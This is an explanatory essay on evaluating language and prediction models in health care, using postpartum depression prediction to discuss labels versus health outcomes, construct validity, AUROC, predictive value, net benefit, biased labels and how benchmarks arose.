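# Evaluating language models in health care: outcomes beyond prediction, and the limits of claims of generality

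## What does it mean to evaluate a language model for health care?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces new text or sorts existing text into categories. Researchers have tried language models on many health care tasks. *NLP for Maternal Healthcare* (Antoniak, Naik and colleagues, 2024) lists extracting facts from clinicians' notes, predicting patients' outcomes, scanning social media for public health trends, answering patients' questions and holding conversations that lead to a diagnosis. Evaluating a language model for health care means gathering evidence about how well it does such a task and whether using it makes patients better off. A model can do its task well without benefiting patients, so most of the difficulty lies in showing that good performance leads to benefit.

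Maternity care is a convenient running example because pregnancy and birth are common and, for many people, are their main contact with the health system. Researchers have also repeatedly tried to predict postpartum depression, which is depression that begins in the months after childbirth.

### Two ways to sort a note

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow: a high one to "all", a very low one to "of". To generate text, a program draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, computes new probabilities and draws again. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which are words or parts of words.)

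Developers train a language model on billions of words, adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct next word more likely. The model learns a good deal in the process, because reliably completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic. Developers then train it further to be an assistant that people can chat with, using instructions paired with responses, human preferences between two responses, and problems with checkable answers.

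Suppose a midwife visits a woman six weeks after she gave birth and writes: "Awake most of the night even when baby sleeps. Tearful. Feels she is no good at this." The task is to label the note "depressed" or "not depressed".

The older approach is to build a model for this job alone. Researchers collect a few thousand notes, label each with the right answer, and train a model on the pairs until its output mostly matches the answers. They often start from a model that already has some general training on text, such as BERT, which converts text into lists of numbers and does not write anything. They then train it further on the notes, which is called fine-tuning. The finished model takes in a note and outputs one of two answers, so it cannot respond to a question about breastfeeding.

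The newer approach is to give a general model a typed request, known as a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare how likely the next word is to be "positive" or "negative". We can do the same with the midwife's note by adding a question with two lettered answers after it and seeing which letter the model makes more likely. Nobody has to train the model on midwives' notes first. Jurafsky and Martin date this change to 2019; until then, people usually solved a language problem by labelling data and training a classifier.

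The same general model, with a different prompt, can translate the note into Spanish or draft a letter to the woman's doctor. This versatility is attractive, but it limits what a test can establish. A test can cover everything the single-task model does, but if the general model is tested only on midwives' notes, it is unclear how much the results apply to the letter.

### Scoring the answers

Sorting the notes is a structured task because each input is a single note and there are only two possible answers. A computer can therefore do the scoring. The recorded answer for each note is its label. Here the label might come from a diagnosis in the woman's medical record, or from her score on a questionnaire about mood, with everyone above some cut-off counted as depressed.

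Researchers test a model on labelled notes held back from training. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, ask that no patient appear in both the training data and the test data, and that the test data represent the people on whom clinicians will use the model. The second condition is easy to overlook. Notes from one teaching hospital in a large city make a good test set for that hospital, but they may not represent patients elsewhere.

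A metric is a rule that turns all of a model's answers into one number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that match the labels. In an invented test set of 100 notes, 12 carry the label "depressed". A model finds 9 of the 12 and wrongly flags 6 of the other 88, so its accuracy is 91 per cent. A program that always answers "not depressed" has an accuracy of 88 per cent, though it finds none of the 12. If the metric is instead the share of the 12 that each one finds, the model scores 75 per cent and the program scores zero. Choosing a metric therefore involves a judgement about which mistakes matter, even when researchers treat the choice as a technical one.

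If other research groups adopt the same notes and metric to compare their models, the two together become a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark roughly as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers shares to compare methods.

Structured tasks remain common in evaluation, even though general models can write at length. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 81.3 per cent of them, at least part of the scoring checked for an exact match with a stored answer, and 40.7 per cent used no other method. Only 13 per cent used human ratings. Exact matching suits a multiple-choice medical exam, but not a reply to a frightened new mother, because there is no stored answer for the reply to match.

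### Three things called an outcome

The word "outcome" needs some care, because different fields use it for different things.

People who build prediction models use "outcome" to mean whatever the model predicts. Collins and colleagues define it as the diagnostic or prognostic event being predicted, and add that machine-learning researchers often call it the label. In the example, the outcome is the word "depressed" attached to a note.

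Clinicians are more likely to use "outcome" to mean a change in a patient's health that follows from care. For example, a patient might recover by the spring or still be ill a year later. "Health outcome" is a less ambiguous term for this.

Evaluation can also include the patient's own account of her care, such as whether the midwife listened when she said she was not coping, and whether anyone explained what would happen next. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this patient experience, and its *What Is Patient Experience?* distinguishes it from satisfaction. Questions about experience ask whether something happened, or how often. Satisfaction also depends on what the patient expected, so a woman who expected very little may be satisfied with a visit in which nobody let her finish a sentence.

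Who supplies the information does not determine which of these categories it belongs to. A mood questionnaire is also a woman's own report, but it describes her health, so it belongs with health outcomes (or with labels, if somebody trains a model on it).

Accurate prediction, better health and a good experience of care don't always occur together. Suppose the model correctly flags the midwife's note, but the local clinic has an eight-month waiting list and the woman's health doesn't improve. Or suppose she is treated and recovers, but she first learned of the flag from a form letter and felt watched. Or the model misses her, but the midwife was paying attention and refers her anyway. Accuracy on the labels measures only whether the model flagged her correctly.

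### Structure, process and outcome

Health services researchers had to decide what to measure long before there were language models to test. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), first published in 1966, sorted the ways of judging care into three categories, and this division is still the usual one.

Structure is the setting in which care happens: the facilities, the equipment, the staff and their qualifications, the way the place is run. Process is what the staff actually do for patients. Outcome is what becomes of the patients, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival. (This is the clinician's sense of the word, not the model-builder's.)

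AIM, a US programme for safer maternity care, uses measures of each kind. In its *Perinatal Mental Health Conditions Patient Safety Bundle Core Data Collection Plan* (2024), one structure measure is whether the hospital has a written protocol for responding to mental health conditions around birth, with different steps for different levels of severity. One process measure is the number of women whose records show that they received spoken and written information about these conditions before going home. For outcomes, AIM's *Patient Safety Bundles* lists severe maternal morbidity, meaning serious complications of pregnancy or birth, and the caesarean rate among first-time mothers with a single, head-down baby at term.

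Each approach has weaknesses. Information about structure is concrete and fairly easy to get, but Donabedian warned that the link from good facilities to good care, or to good results, is often not well established. Process measures show whether staff practised medicine properly by current standards, which may be what one wants to know, but those standards can be wrong. He called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care, but he also described their limits. Factors other than medical care affect outcomes, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad one does not show where the care went wrong. Whether a result is good can also depend on the patient. Doctors considered it sound practice to fix a dislocated hip in a certain position, but this could cripple Navajo patients who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

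*Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from AHRQ, gives the use of electronic medical records as an example of a structural measure. A language model that sorts notes seems to belong in the same category, since it is a piece of equipment. If so, Donabedian's warning about structure applies to it too. A high score shows that the clinic has a good instrument, but somebody still has to find out what the staff do with it and how the patients fare.

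Patient experience is harder to classify because it can be both a part of good care and a result of it. Donabedian listed the acceptability of care to the patient under process, and patients' attitudes and satisfactions under outcomes, among those that are difficult to measure. *Quality of care for pregnant women and newborns* (Tunçalp, Were and colleagues, 2015), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), divides process into the provision of care and the experience of care. Experience here means that a woman understands what is happening to her, that staff treat her with respect, and that she has the emotional support she chooses. The paper also lists "people-centred outcomes" alongside health outcomes. The choice of category matters little as long as somebody collects the information.

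### Proxies and construct validity

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about because it is easier to record. In AIM's plan, for example, the "outcome" measure for women with a mental health condition is the share who received treatment, or a referral to treatment, before they left hospital after the birth. In Donabedian's terms, this is a measure of process, used as a proxy for recovery. AIM uses it because data on care before and after the hospital stay are not universally accessible. The proxy is sensible because a woman who is neither treated nor referred is less likely to recover. But it also counts as successes women who began treatment early in pregnancy and soon stopped, and women who never take up their referral. It misses depression that begins a month after a woman goes home, though AIM offers optional measures of screening at later visits.

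Evaluations of language models tend to use the label on a clinical note as a proxy for the illness, and then the score on those labels as a proxy for usefulness in a clinic. Donabedian had already raised the problem with labels when he wrote that anyone who judges care from clinical records has to ask whether they are "rating the record or the care provided". He cited a hospital whose pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples taken by scraping the womb. When an investigator had the evidence checked, the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. A model that reproduced that pathologist's reports perfectly would have scored 100 per cent for accuracy while being wrong about more than half of the patients.

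Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike height. Depression and "clinical reasoning" are both constructs. The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955 along with two checks. Different measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of something else (discriminant validity). For the midwife's notes, the model's output should agree with the judgment of a psychiatrist who interviews the women. If it agrees just as well with how little the baby sleeps, the model may be detecting signs of having a newborn rather than depression.

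Neither check gives a clear pass or fail, and many benchmark developers offer no evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of it in 53.4 per cent of the articles they reviewed, counting even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions.

### Two questions about any evaluation

Evaluating a language model for health care includes asking whether the right things are measured. Antoniak and colleagues observed that most language-processing research on maternal health deals with structured tasks with easily obtained outcomes, such as predicting postpartum depression, and they argued that a good experience of birth should count too. Health services have a similar gap in what they measure. *Developing measures for WHO recommendations on antenatal care* found 39 existing measures for the content of routine care in pregnancy and none for women's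 experience of it.

Another question is whether it is clear what was measured. For the midwife's notes it is fairly clear, whatever one thinks of the labels, because the notes, the two possible answers and the metric are all specified. It is much less clear when a developer calls a model good at medicine. Antoniak and colleagues mentioned this problem only in a parenthesis, remarking that the supposed generality of current models can leave them without a clear evaluation. A research group can report exactly how it scored a task that patients don't care about, and it can also claim an ability that patients would want without making clear which patients, questions and answers the claim is based on.

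## What does a score for predicting postpartum depression establish?

A good score establishes that a model can roughly rank women by how likely they are to be classified later as depressed on a particular questionnaire or in a medical record, at least among women like those in the data. That is worth knowing, but it is narrow, and many published scores support less because of how the researchers chose the label or ran the test.

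Most models that predict postpartum depression use tables of facts such as age, income and past diagnoses, and are not language models. The few that read text rely on the same labels and measures, so this section starts with the models that use tables.

### One study from start to finish

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an explainable XGBoost model*, followed the usual steps more carefully than most. They considered 613 women who gave birth at two Chinese hospitals between 2023 and 2025 and kept 553; most of the others had incomplete data. They built the model using the 403 women from one hospital and set aside the 150 from the other for external validation.

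The predictors are the facts that go into the model. Here they included age, education, income, number of pregnancies and type of delivery, along with the women's answers about their marriage, sleep, stressful events since the birth and low mood during pregnancy. The researchers had all of this before they measured the outcome.

The label came from the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that the women filled in six weeks after the birth. A score of 9 or more out of 30 counted as positive. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is a positive screen, not a diagnosis, because no psychiatrist interviewed the women.

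The researchers randomly split the 403 women into a training group of 322 and a held-out group of 81. They used cross-validation to compare five kinds of model within the training group. They divided the 322 women into five parts, trained each model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They chose XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

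Internal validation tests the finished model on held-back patients from the same source, here the 81 women, while external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere, here the 150 women at the second hospital. The model's main score (AUROC, explained below) was 0.895 in cross-validation, 0.845 in the internal test and 0.820 in the external test. A modest decline like this is normal. The external score is imprecise because the test included only 150 women, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.743 to 0.889.

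The model also overestimated risk at the second hospital, where 26 per cent of women screened positive, compared with 38 per cent at the first. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model can be good at ranking women by risk and still be badly calibrated, which matters if a midwife tells a woman that her risk is 40 per cent.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUROC

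A model that predicts postpartum depression gives each woman a risk between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a cut-off above which the clinic acts. At that cut-off, sensitivity is the share of women with the label whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of women without the label whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have the label, which is probably what a midwife most wants to know when she sees a flag.

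AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with the label than to a randomly chosen woman without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

AUROC summarises a model's performance across every cut-off, but a clinic uses only one, so a model with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at that cut-off. *Artificial intelligence-oriented predictive model for the risk of postpartum depression* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 studies, including a master's thesis on women in a farming county in Yunnan. The best model in the thesis had an AUROC of 0.873 and an accuracy of 87.3 per cent, but it found only 25.8 per cent of the cases. The published figures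 imply that about 15 per cent of the women were cases, so a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 85 per cent of the time.

### A thousand births

Hochman, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a machine learning‐based postpartum depression prediction model*, used data on 214,359 births recorded by Israel's largest health maintenance organisation. Their model had an AUROC of 0.712. When they flagged the tenth of women with the highest predicted risk, sensitivity was 0.349 and specificity 0.905.

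Suppose a clinic applies this flag to 1,000 births, and 10 per cent of the women become depressed (an illustrative figure). Of the 100 who do, the model finds about 35 and misses 65. Of the 900 who do not, it wrongly flags 9.5 per cent, or about 86. That makes roughly 120 flags, of which 35 are right, for a positive predictive value of 29 per cent. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

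Whether 35 cases found are worth 86 false alarms depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Net benefit puts that judgement into the calculation:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of women and p is the threshold probability, the risk at which one would be undecided about acting. Choosing p = 10 per cent means treating one case found as worth nine false alarms. The flag's net benefit is then 0.0349 − 0.0855 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.025. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and in this example so does flagging everybody, because the 100 cases found are offset by 900 false alarms. The model therefore does better than either, and its net benefit is the same as finding about 25 cases per thousand births with no false alarms.

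In the Israeli data, however, only 1.9 per cent of births met the definition of postpartum depression. The same flag looks quite different at that rate:

| Per 1,000 births | 10% prevalence | 1.9% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the label | 100 | 19 |
| Found | 35 | 7 |
| Missed | 65 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 86 | 93 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 7% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.025 | −0.004 |

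Hochman and colleagues report a predictive value of 0.074, slightly above the 0.066 that this calculation gives. The two figures would match if about 2.1 per cent of the women in their validation set were cases. Either way, about one flag in 14 or 15 is correct. Because the net benefit is negative, someone who thinks finding a case is worth nine false alarms would do better to flag nobody than to use this cut-off, though someone who thinks it is worth 19 (a 5 per cent threshold) would still gain a little from it.

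The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but in practice they often shift. Still, the 10 per cent column has a close real counterpart in a US model described by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Its developers used the records of 29,168 people who gave birth at eight hospitals and had no earlier depression. According to MGH Psychiatry News' *Using AI and Data from the Medical Record*, the model had an AUROC of 0.721, and 28.8 per cent of its flags were correct.

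The 1.9 per cent is suspiciously low, since estimates of how many new mothers have postpartum depression commonly run from 10 to 20 per cent. Hochman and colleagues counted a woman as a case if she had a new diagnosis of depression or an antidepressant prescription within a year of the birth, so they did not count depressed women who never told a doctor. Some of the 93 "wrongly flagged" women may therefore have been depressed, and the model may have missed more than 12 women who were.

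### What counted as depression

Of the 11 studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, seven used the Edinburgh questionnaire, four with a cut-off of 9 and three with a cut-off of 10. In two of the seven, both Spanish, women who scored 9 or more then had a diagnostic interview. Another study used a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9, a general depression questionnaire with nine items. A US study used the two-item version and counted one positive answer as enough. The remaining two, the Israeli study and a British one, relied on medical records. The British study accepted a diagnosis, an antidepressant or a non-drug treatment for depression. Xia and colleagues' table lists the Israeli label as requiring both a diagnosis and a prescription, but according to the study's own abstract either was enough. Eight studies measured depression at times ranging from one week to a year after the birth, and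 three did not state when they measured it.

The larger review, *AI for Detecting and Predicting Postpartum Depression* (Alkhateeb, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026), covers 65 studies up to February 2025 and has the same mixture. Researchers tried to predict later depression in 80 per cent of the studies and to detect existing depression in 22 per cent (one study did both). The label came from the Edinburgh questionnaire in 56.9 per cent of studies and from diagnosis codes in about 12 per cent. In 27 studies, the researchers did not report when they had measured the outcome.

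All this matters if the choice of label substantially changes the score. Ma, Horvath and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*. They took the records of 12,284 women who had given birth at one US hospital and trained the same kind of model seven times, changing only the definition of depression and, with it, which women had enough data to include.

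| What counted as postpartum depression | Women | Share with the label | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code specific to the period after birth | 12,284 | 9.9% | 0.699 | 0.236 |
| Edinburgh score of 10 or more | 8,809 | 15.6% | 0.728 | 0.358 |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 942 | 45.1% | 0.661 | 0.541 |
| Either questionnaire | 8,994 | 18.3% | 0.739 | 0.380 |
| Either questionnaire, or the specific code | 8,994 | 22.1% | 0.733 | 0.446 |
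| The same, leaving out women with signs of depression in pregnancy | 7,105 | 15.8% | 0.659 | 0.265 |
| Any depression code after the birth | 12,284 | 15.9% | 0.754 | 0.450 |

The highest AUROC came from the label "any depression code", which Ma and colleagues distrust. Hospital systems often carry an old diagnosis forward, so a model can do well on this label by predicting that a woman with depression on file before the birth will still have it on file afterwards. When Ma and colleagues left out women who already showed signs of depression in pregnancy, the AUROC fell to 0.659. They reject that definition because it removes the women at highest risk and produces a model that cannot serve them. But a midwife already knows to watch a woman with a history of depression, and would presumably get more from a prediction about a woman with no such history, for whom the model did worst.

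The AUROC depended much more on the choice of label than on the choice of algorithm, although much of the literature is about which algorithm is best. Changing the label moved the AUROC by almost 0.1, whereas four algorithms scored between 0.721 and 0.733 on the label that Ma and colleagues preferred.

### Tests that flatter the model

Alkhateeb and colleagues describe external validation as scarce. In Xia and colleagues' review, four of the 11 models had been externally validated, two of them only on patients from a later period. Xia and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at risk of bias but called the models' overall performance excellent.

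Ma and colleagues show how much a change of setting can lower a model's score. They trained a model on PRAMS, a US survey of women who have recently given birth, and it scored 0.730 on other women in the survey. A reduced model, which used only the questions that had a match in their hospital's records, scored 0.673 on the survey and 0.646 on the hospital's own patients. Most of the drop came from information that the hospital did not have.

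Other scores are too high because of a mistake in the test. Cases of depression are usually the minority, so some researchers add artificial cases to the training data by blending real ones. This does no harm if the test data are left unchanged. Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning-Based Predictive Modeling of Postpartum Depression*, reported an AUROC of 0.884 on the PRAMS survey, one of the highest in the field. Ma and colleagues concluded that the test data had probably contained artificial cases too. They got 0.897 when they repeated the procedure with artificial cases in the test data, but 0.730 on the original survey data. Xia and colleagues' review, published the same month, still presents the 0.884 as good performance.

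The averages in reviews are hard to interpret. Alkhateeb and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.81 across 176 results, which range from 0.312 (much worse than chance) to 1 (perfect). That mean combines studies with different definitions of postpartum depression, different populations and, in some cases, faulty tests. The highest average for any algorithm in the review, 0.986, is based on three results.

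A fairer comparison is with what clinics already use. *Estimation of postpartum depression risk from electronic health records using machine learning* (Amit, Girshovitz and colleagues, 2021) studied 266,544 first-time mothers in the UK, using diagnoses and treatment to identify depression. According to the summary in *Analysis of postpartum and other depression detection* (Revathy and Victor, 2026), the model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on medical records. Adding those records to the Edinburgh questionnaire raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.844. The ten-question questionnaire therefore predicted depression better than the medical records did, but combining the two worked best. Alkhateeb and colleagues note that few research groups make this comparison.

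### Text and speech

Only three of the 65 studies in Alkhateeb and colleagues' review used natural language processing, the field that includes language models. Text can carry a real signal. The meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* includes a 2022 study in which pregnant women answered open-ended questions about their pregnancy. A fairly simple statistical model of their word use scored 0.87, but the label was again a questionnaire score, this time from the Edinburgh questionnaire.

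*Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez, 2025) describes a system that screens women through free conversation, and reports results of about 90 per cent on every measure. A chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then, asks about eight symptoms and turns each reply into a category such as "yes", "sometimes" or "no". A separate classifier then uses these categories and the woman's age to predict whether she has postpartum depression.

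García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez tested the chatbot and the classifier separately. The chatbot correctly categorised 88.5 per cent of 200 synthetic sentences. The classifier was 91.4 per cent accurate on 1,491 survey responses that are publicly available on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. Those responses were already in categories, so the classifier's test involved no conversation. The paper notes that the study had no human participants.

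The survey's label is a bigger problem. In *A method for predicting postpartum depression via an ensemble neural network model*, Lin and Zhou (2025) used a Kaggle file of 1,503 responses with the same eight symptoms and the same split, 65 per cent positive and 35 per cent negative, so it is almost certainly the same file. They labelled a woman positive if she had answered yes to "Feeling anxious". They defend this choice by noting that 66 per cent of depressed mothers also have an anxiety disorder. But that is not the share of anxious mothers who are depressed, and plenty of people with a newborn are anxious. If the files are the same, the 90 per cent measures how well one can guess whether a woman ticked anxiety from whether she ticked sadness, guilt and poor sleep.

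Even if the label were sound, the survey would be unlike most clinics, because 65 per cent of the women in it were positive. The best classifier found 97.5 per cent of the positives and correctly cleared 80.1 per cent of the negatives. At 10 per cent prevalence, about 35 per cent of the women it flagged would be positive, compared with 90 per cent in the survey. Other groups have also used the file, and Revathy and Victor's review includes two more studies with 1,503 responses, one of which reported 97 per cent accuracy.

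Newer work with language models has better labels, though not for postpartum depression. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used a language model to pick out factors linked to depression from interview transcripts, then a simple regression to turn those factors into a predicted score on the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire. The dataset had 186 interviews, and predictions for the test portion were off by an average of 2.91 points on a scale that runs to 24. An advantage of this method is that a clinician can look at the factors and disagree with them. Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, used clinicians' notes and a scale on which clinicians rate how ill a patient is, which is closer to a diagnosis than a survey answer is.

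### Who gets the label

A woman's medical record contains a label for postpartum depression only if she attends an appointment, someone asks how she is, she answers frankly, and the clinic writes it down. Any of these steps can fail. *Factors associated with postpartum depression symptoms following antepartum hospitalization* (2026) had to exclude 2,551 of 6,712 eligible patients (38 per cent) because their records held no Edinburgh score from after the birth.

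These failures also don't affect all women equally. At the hospital that Ma and colleagues studied, staff had screened 57.4 per cent of Hispanic women with one of the two questionnaires, compared with 67.9 per cent of all women. Among women with enough data to include, 13.2 per cent of Hispanic women had the depression label, compared with 22.1 per cent overall. Ma and colleagues suspect that much of this gap reflects under-reporting and poor documentation. Their model was also slightly worse at ranking Hispanic women than at ranking white women (0.713 against 0.726), though this difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider in the much larger PRAMS survey (0.699 against 0.735) and is unlikely to be due to chance.

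Researchers have several measures of whether a model treats groups equally, most of which assume that the label is correct. *Preparing for the bedside*, a 2024 study of a postpartum depression model moving toward clinical use, compared white patients with all others on several of these measures. Statistical parity means that the model flags both groups equally often. Equal opportunity means that its sensitivity is the same in both groups, and predictive parity means that its positive predictive value is the same.

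A model can pass the equal opportunity test and still be unfair. In an invented example, two groups each contain 100 depressed women, and doctors diagnose 80 in the first group and 50 in the second. A model trained on those diagnoses flags 60 per cent of the diagnosed women in each group and none of the undiagnosed women. Its measured sensitivity is the same in both groups, but it has found 48 of the depressed women in the first group and only 30 in the second. An evaluator could not detect this gap from the data, because the women whom the doctors missed are counted as healthy.

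One remedy is to change the label the model is trained to predict. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) trained models on the records of 19,430 patients to predict high scores on screening questionnaires. The models flagged women from racial and ethnic minorities more often than white women, and missed a smaller share of their cases. The difference averaged 18.4 percentage points, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *EHR-based models show promise in predicting postpartum depression*. Wong and colleagues conclude that these models did not repeat the historical bias against minority patients.

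Their average AUROCs were only 0.602 to 0.635, well below most of the scores above. The datasets differ too much for a firm comparison, but some models may score higher partly because they predict who gets a diagnosis, which is easier than predicting who becomes ill. Questionnaire labels are incomplete too, because women who aren't screened have no score. A model that flags one group more often may also raise more false alarms in that group, which is harmful if a flag brings unwanted attention as well as help.

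### From a flag to treatment

Like accuracy, AUROC does not measure whether the flagged women are treated or recover, or how a false alarm affects a woman. In the worked example, 86 women in every thousand would learn, in the first weeks with a new baby, that a computer predicts they will become depressed. Some might welcome the extra attention, but others might worry or hesitate to be open with a midwife afterwards. Each follow-up appointment also takes time that another patient could have used.

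The case for such a score is that clinicians cannot treat a woman they have not identified. Andersson, Bathula and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting women with depressive symptoms postpartum with machine learning methods* that preventive help is cost-efficient among women at high risk, but that clinics are poor at identifying them. A questionnaire detects symptoms a woman already has, whereas a model run when she leaves hospital could identify her earlier, while prevention is still possible. Screening for depression around birth is also established practice, and the US obstetricians' guideline, ACOG's *Screening and Diagnosis of Mental Health Conditions During Pregnancy* (2023), includes recommendations on how to do it.

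This is a good argument for building such models, provided that treatment follows, but it doesn't show that any particular model helps. Evidence for screening is evidence for a whole programme in which staff ask the questions, follow up the answers and offer care. That evidence applies to a model that replaces the questionnaire only if the model finds much the same women. If it finds different women, earlier and without symptoms, researchers still have to show that help given at that point works for them.

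The benefit also shrinks at each step between the flag and recovery. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 35 women correctly flagged per thousand births accept help, and that it makes a lasting difference to a third of those who accept (both proportions are invented). Seven women are then better off, but if the ordinary questionnaire at six weeks would have led to the same result for five of them, the model has helped two.

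## Why has research concentrated on outcomes of this kind?

The main reason is probably convenience. Diagnoses and questionnaire scores are already on file, a computer can check a model's answers against them at almost no cost, and the results are easy to compare and publish. Medical records seldom show whether a midwife listened. Researchers also favour these outcomes because labelling text by hand is expensive and privacy rules keep most patient records out of reach.

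### What researchers have tested

Antoniak and colleagues noticed that many earlier language-processing studies of maternal health tried to monitor or predict mothers' psychological states. Most drew on either social media or electronic health records, with social media more prominent at language-processing venues. They gave no counts, so this is an informed impression. The few studies they cite include exceptions. One extracted information about breastfeeding from drug labels, and another used language processing to help analyse phone interviews about it.

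In a systematic review in JAMA, Bedi and colleagues (2025) examined 519 evaluations of language models across health care, published from 2022 to early 2024. Researchers tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, in 44.5 per cent of them and diagnosis in 19.5 per cent. Only 5 per cent used data from the care of real patients. Researchers assessed fairness, bias or toxicity in 15.8 per cent and considered the practicalities of deployment in 4.6 per cent. Exam answers are as convenient to test against as recorded diagnoses, because someone has already written down the right answer.

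The studies in a later review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), look more varied. In all 49, one language model graded the output of another. Seventeen dealt with medical knowledge and reasoning, 17 with clinical documents such as summaries and reports, and six with patient education and communication. Researchers may be branching out now that a model can grade free text, but this review included only studies that used a model as the grader, so the two reviews don't establish a trend.

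These figures don't show whether researchers are neglecting anything people want. Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering that in *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs*. They catalogued 450 datasets for biomedical and clinical language processing, and counted 205 as benchmarks because other researchers could get the data and the scoring method was clear. Of the 135 benchmarks with some clinical relevance, only 18 represented an actual clinical task, such as answering a doctor's question. The other 117 tested narrower technical skills, such as extracting terms from a document.

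Blagec and colleagues then matched the benchmarks to an earlier survey in which health care workers rated how much they wanted to automate each part of their work. These are seven of the 15 activities that clinicians most wanted to automate, among those that language processing might help with:

| Rank | Work activity | Benchmarks for the task itself | Benchmarks for related skills |
|---|---|---|---|
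| 1 | Write reports or evaluations | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Enter patient or treatment data into computers | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Develop treatment plans | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Process medical billing information | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | Review professional literature | 4 | 9 |
| 14 | Gather information from patient histories | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | Process X-rays or other medical images | 9 | 24 |

Eleven of the 15 activities had no benchmark for the task itself, and the activity with the most benchmarks ranked last. The literature search ended in November 2020, before the current chatbots, so the exact numbers are out of date. The survey asked about clinicians' work, not what patients want from their care, so a benchmark could match the clinicians' wishes perfectly and still leave out the experience of birth.

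### The Common Task Framework

The practice of scoring models against stored answers grew out of criticism of early machine translation research. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American work in the field for the government. He concluded that researchers were too taken with glamorous theories and paid too little attention to how well their systems translated. Funding then almost disappeared. As Raji and colleagues recount, the Common Task Framework, which scores models against stored answers, emerged in the 1980s in response to this criticism. With data from IBM and sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency, it became the usual way to work on translation and speech recognition.

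*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), which defends the method, credits the idea to the computational linguist Mark Liberman and describes three parts:

- a public training dataset, in which each case has a list of features and a label
- a set of competitors, who all try to find a rule that infers the label from the features
- a scoring referee, who runs each rule and automatically reports its accuracy.

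The referee keeps the test cases hidden, so competitors can't tune their rules to them. A famous example is the Netflix Challenge, which offered a million dollars for the best predictions of which films customers would choose. (Netflix never put the winning algorithm into use, so a good score did not guarantee a useful product even there.)

The referee needs the right answer to every test case before scoring starts. A questionnaire score from six weeks after the birth can serve as that answer. The referee can't know whether a midwife's visit helped a woman, because nobody can observe how she fared both with and without the visit. *Statistical modeling* (2020) makes this point about causal questions in general. Common tasks work well when there is a clear, observable outcome to predict, but scoring a contest about causes requires additional assumptions.

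The framework also allows for patient experience, since a researcher can ask a woman whether the midwife listened and use her answer as a label. But somebody has to ask her, whereas the hospital has already recorded her diagnosis for its own purposes.

### From a database to a published score

Researchers elsewhere can get access to MIMIC, a database of intensive care records from a single American hospital. It contains clinicians' notes alongside coded facts about the same patients, such as their diagnoses, how long they stayed and whether they died. A researcher can therefore use a note as the input and a coded fact as the label without asking a clinician to read the notes.

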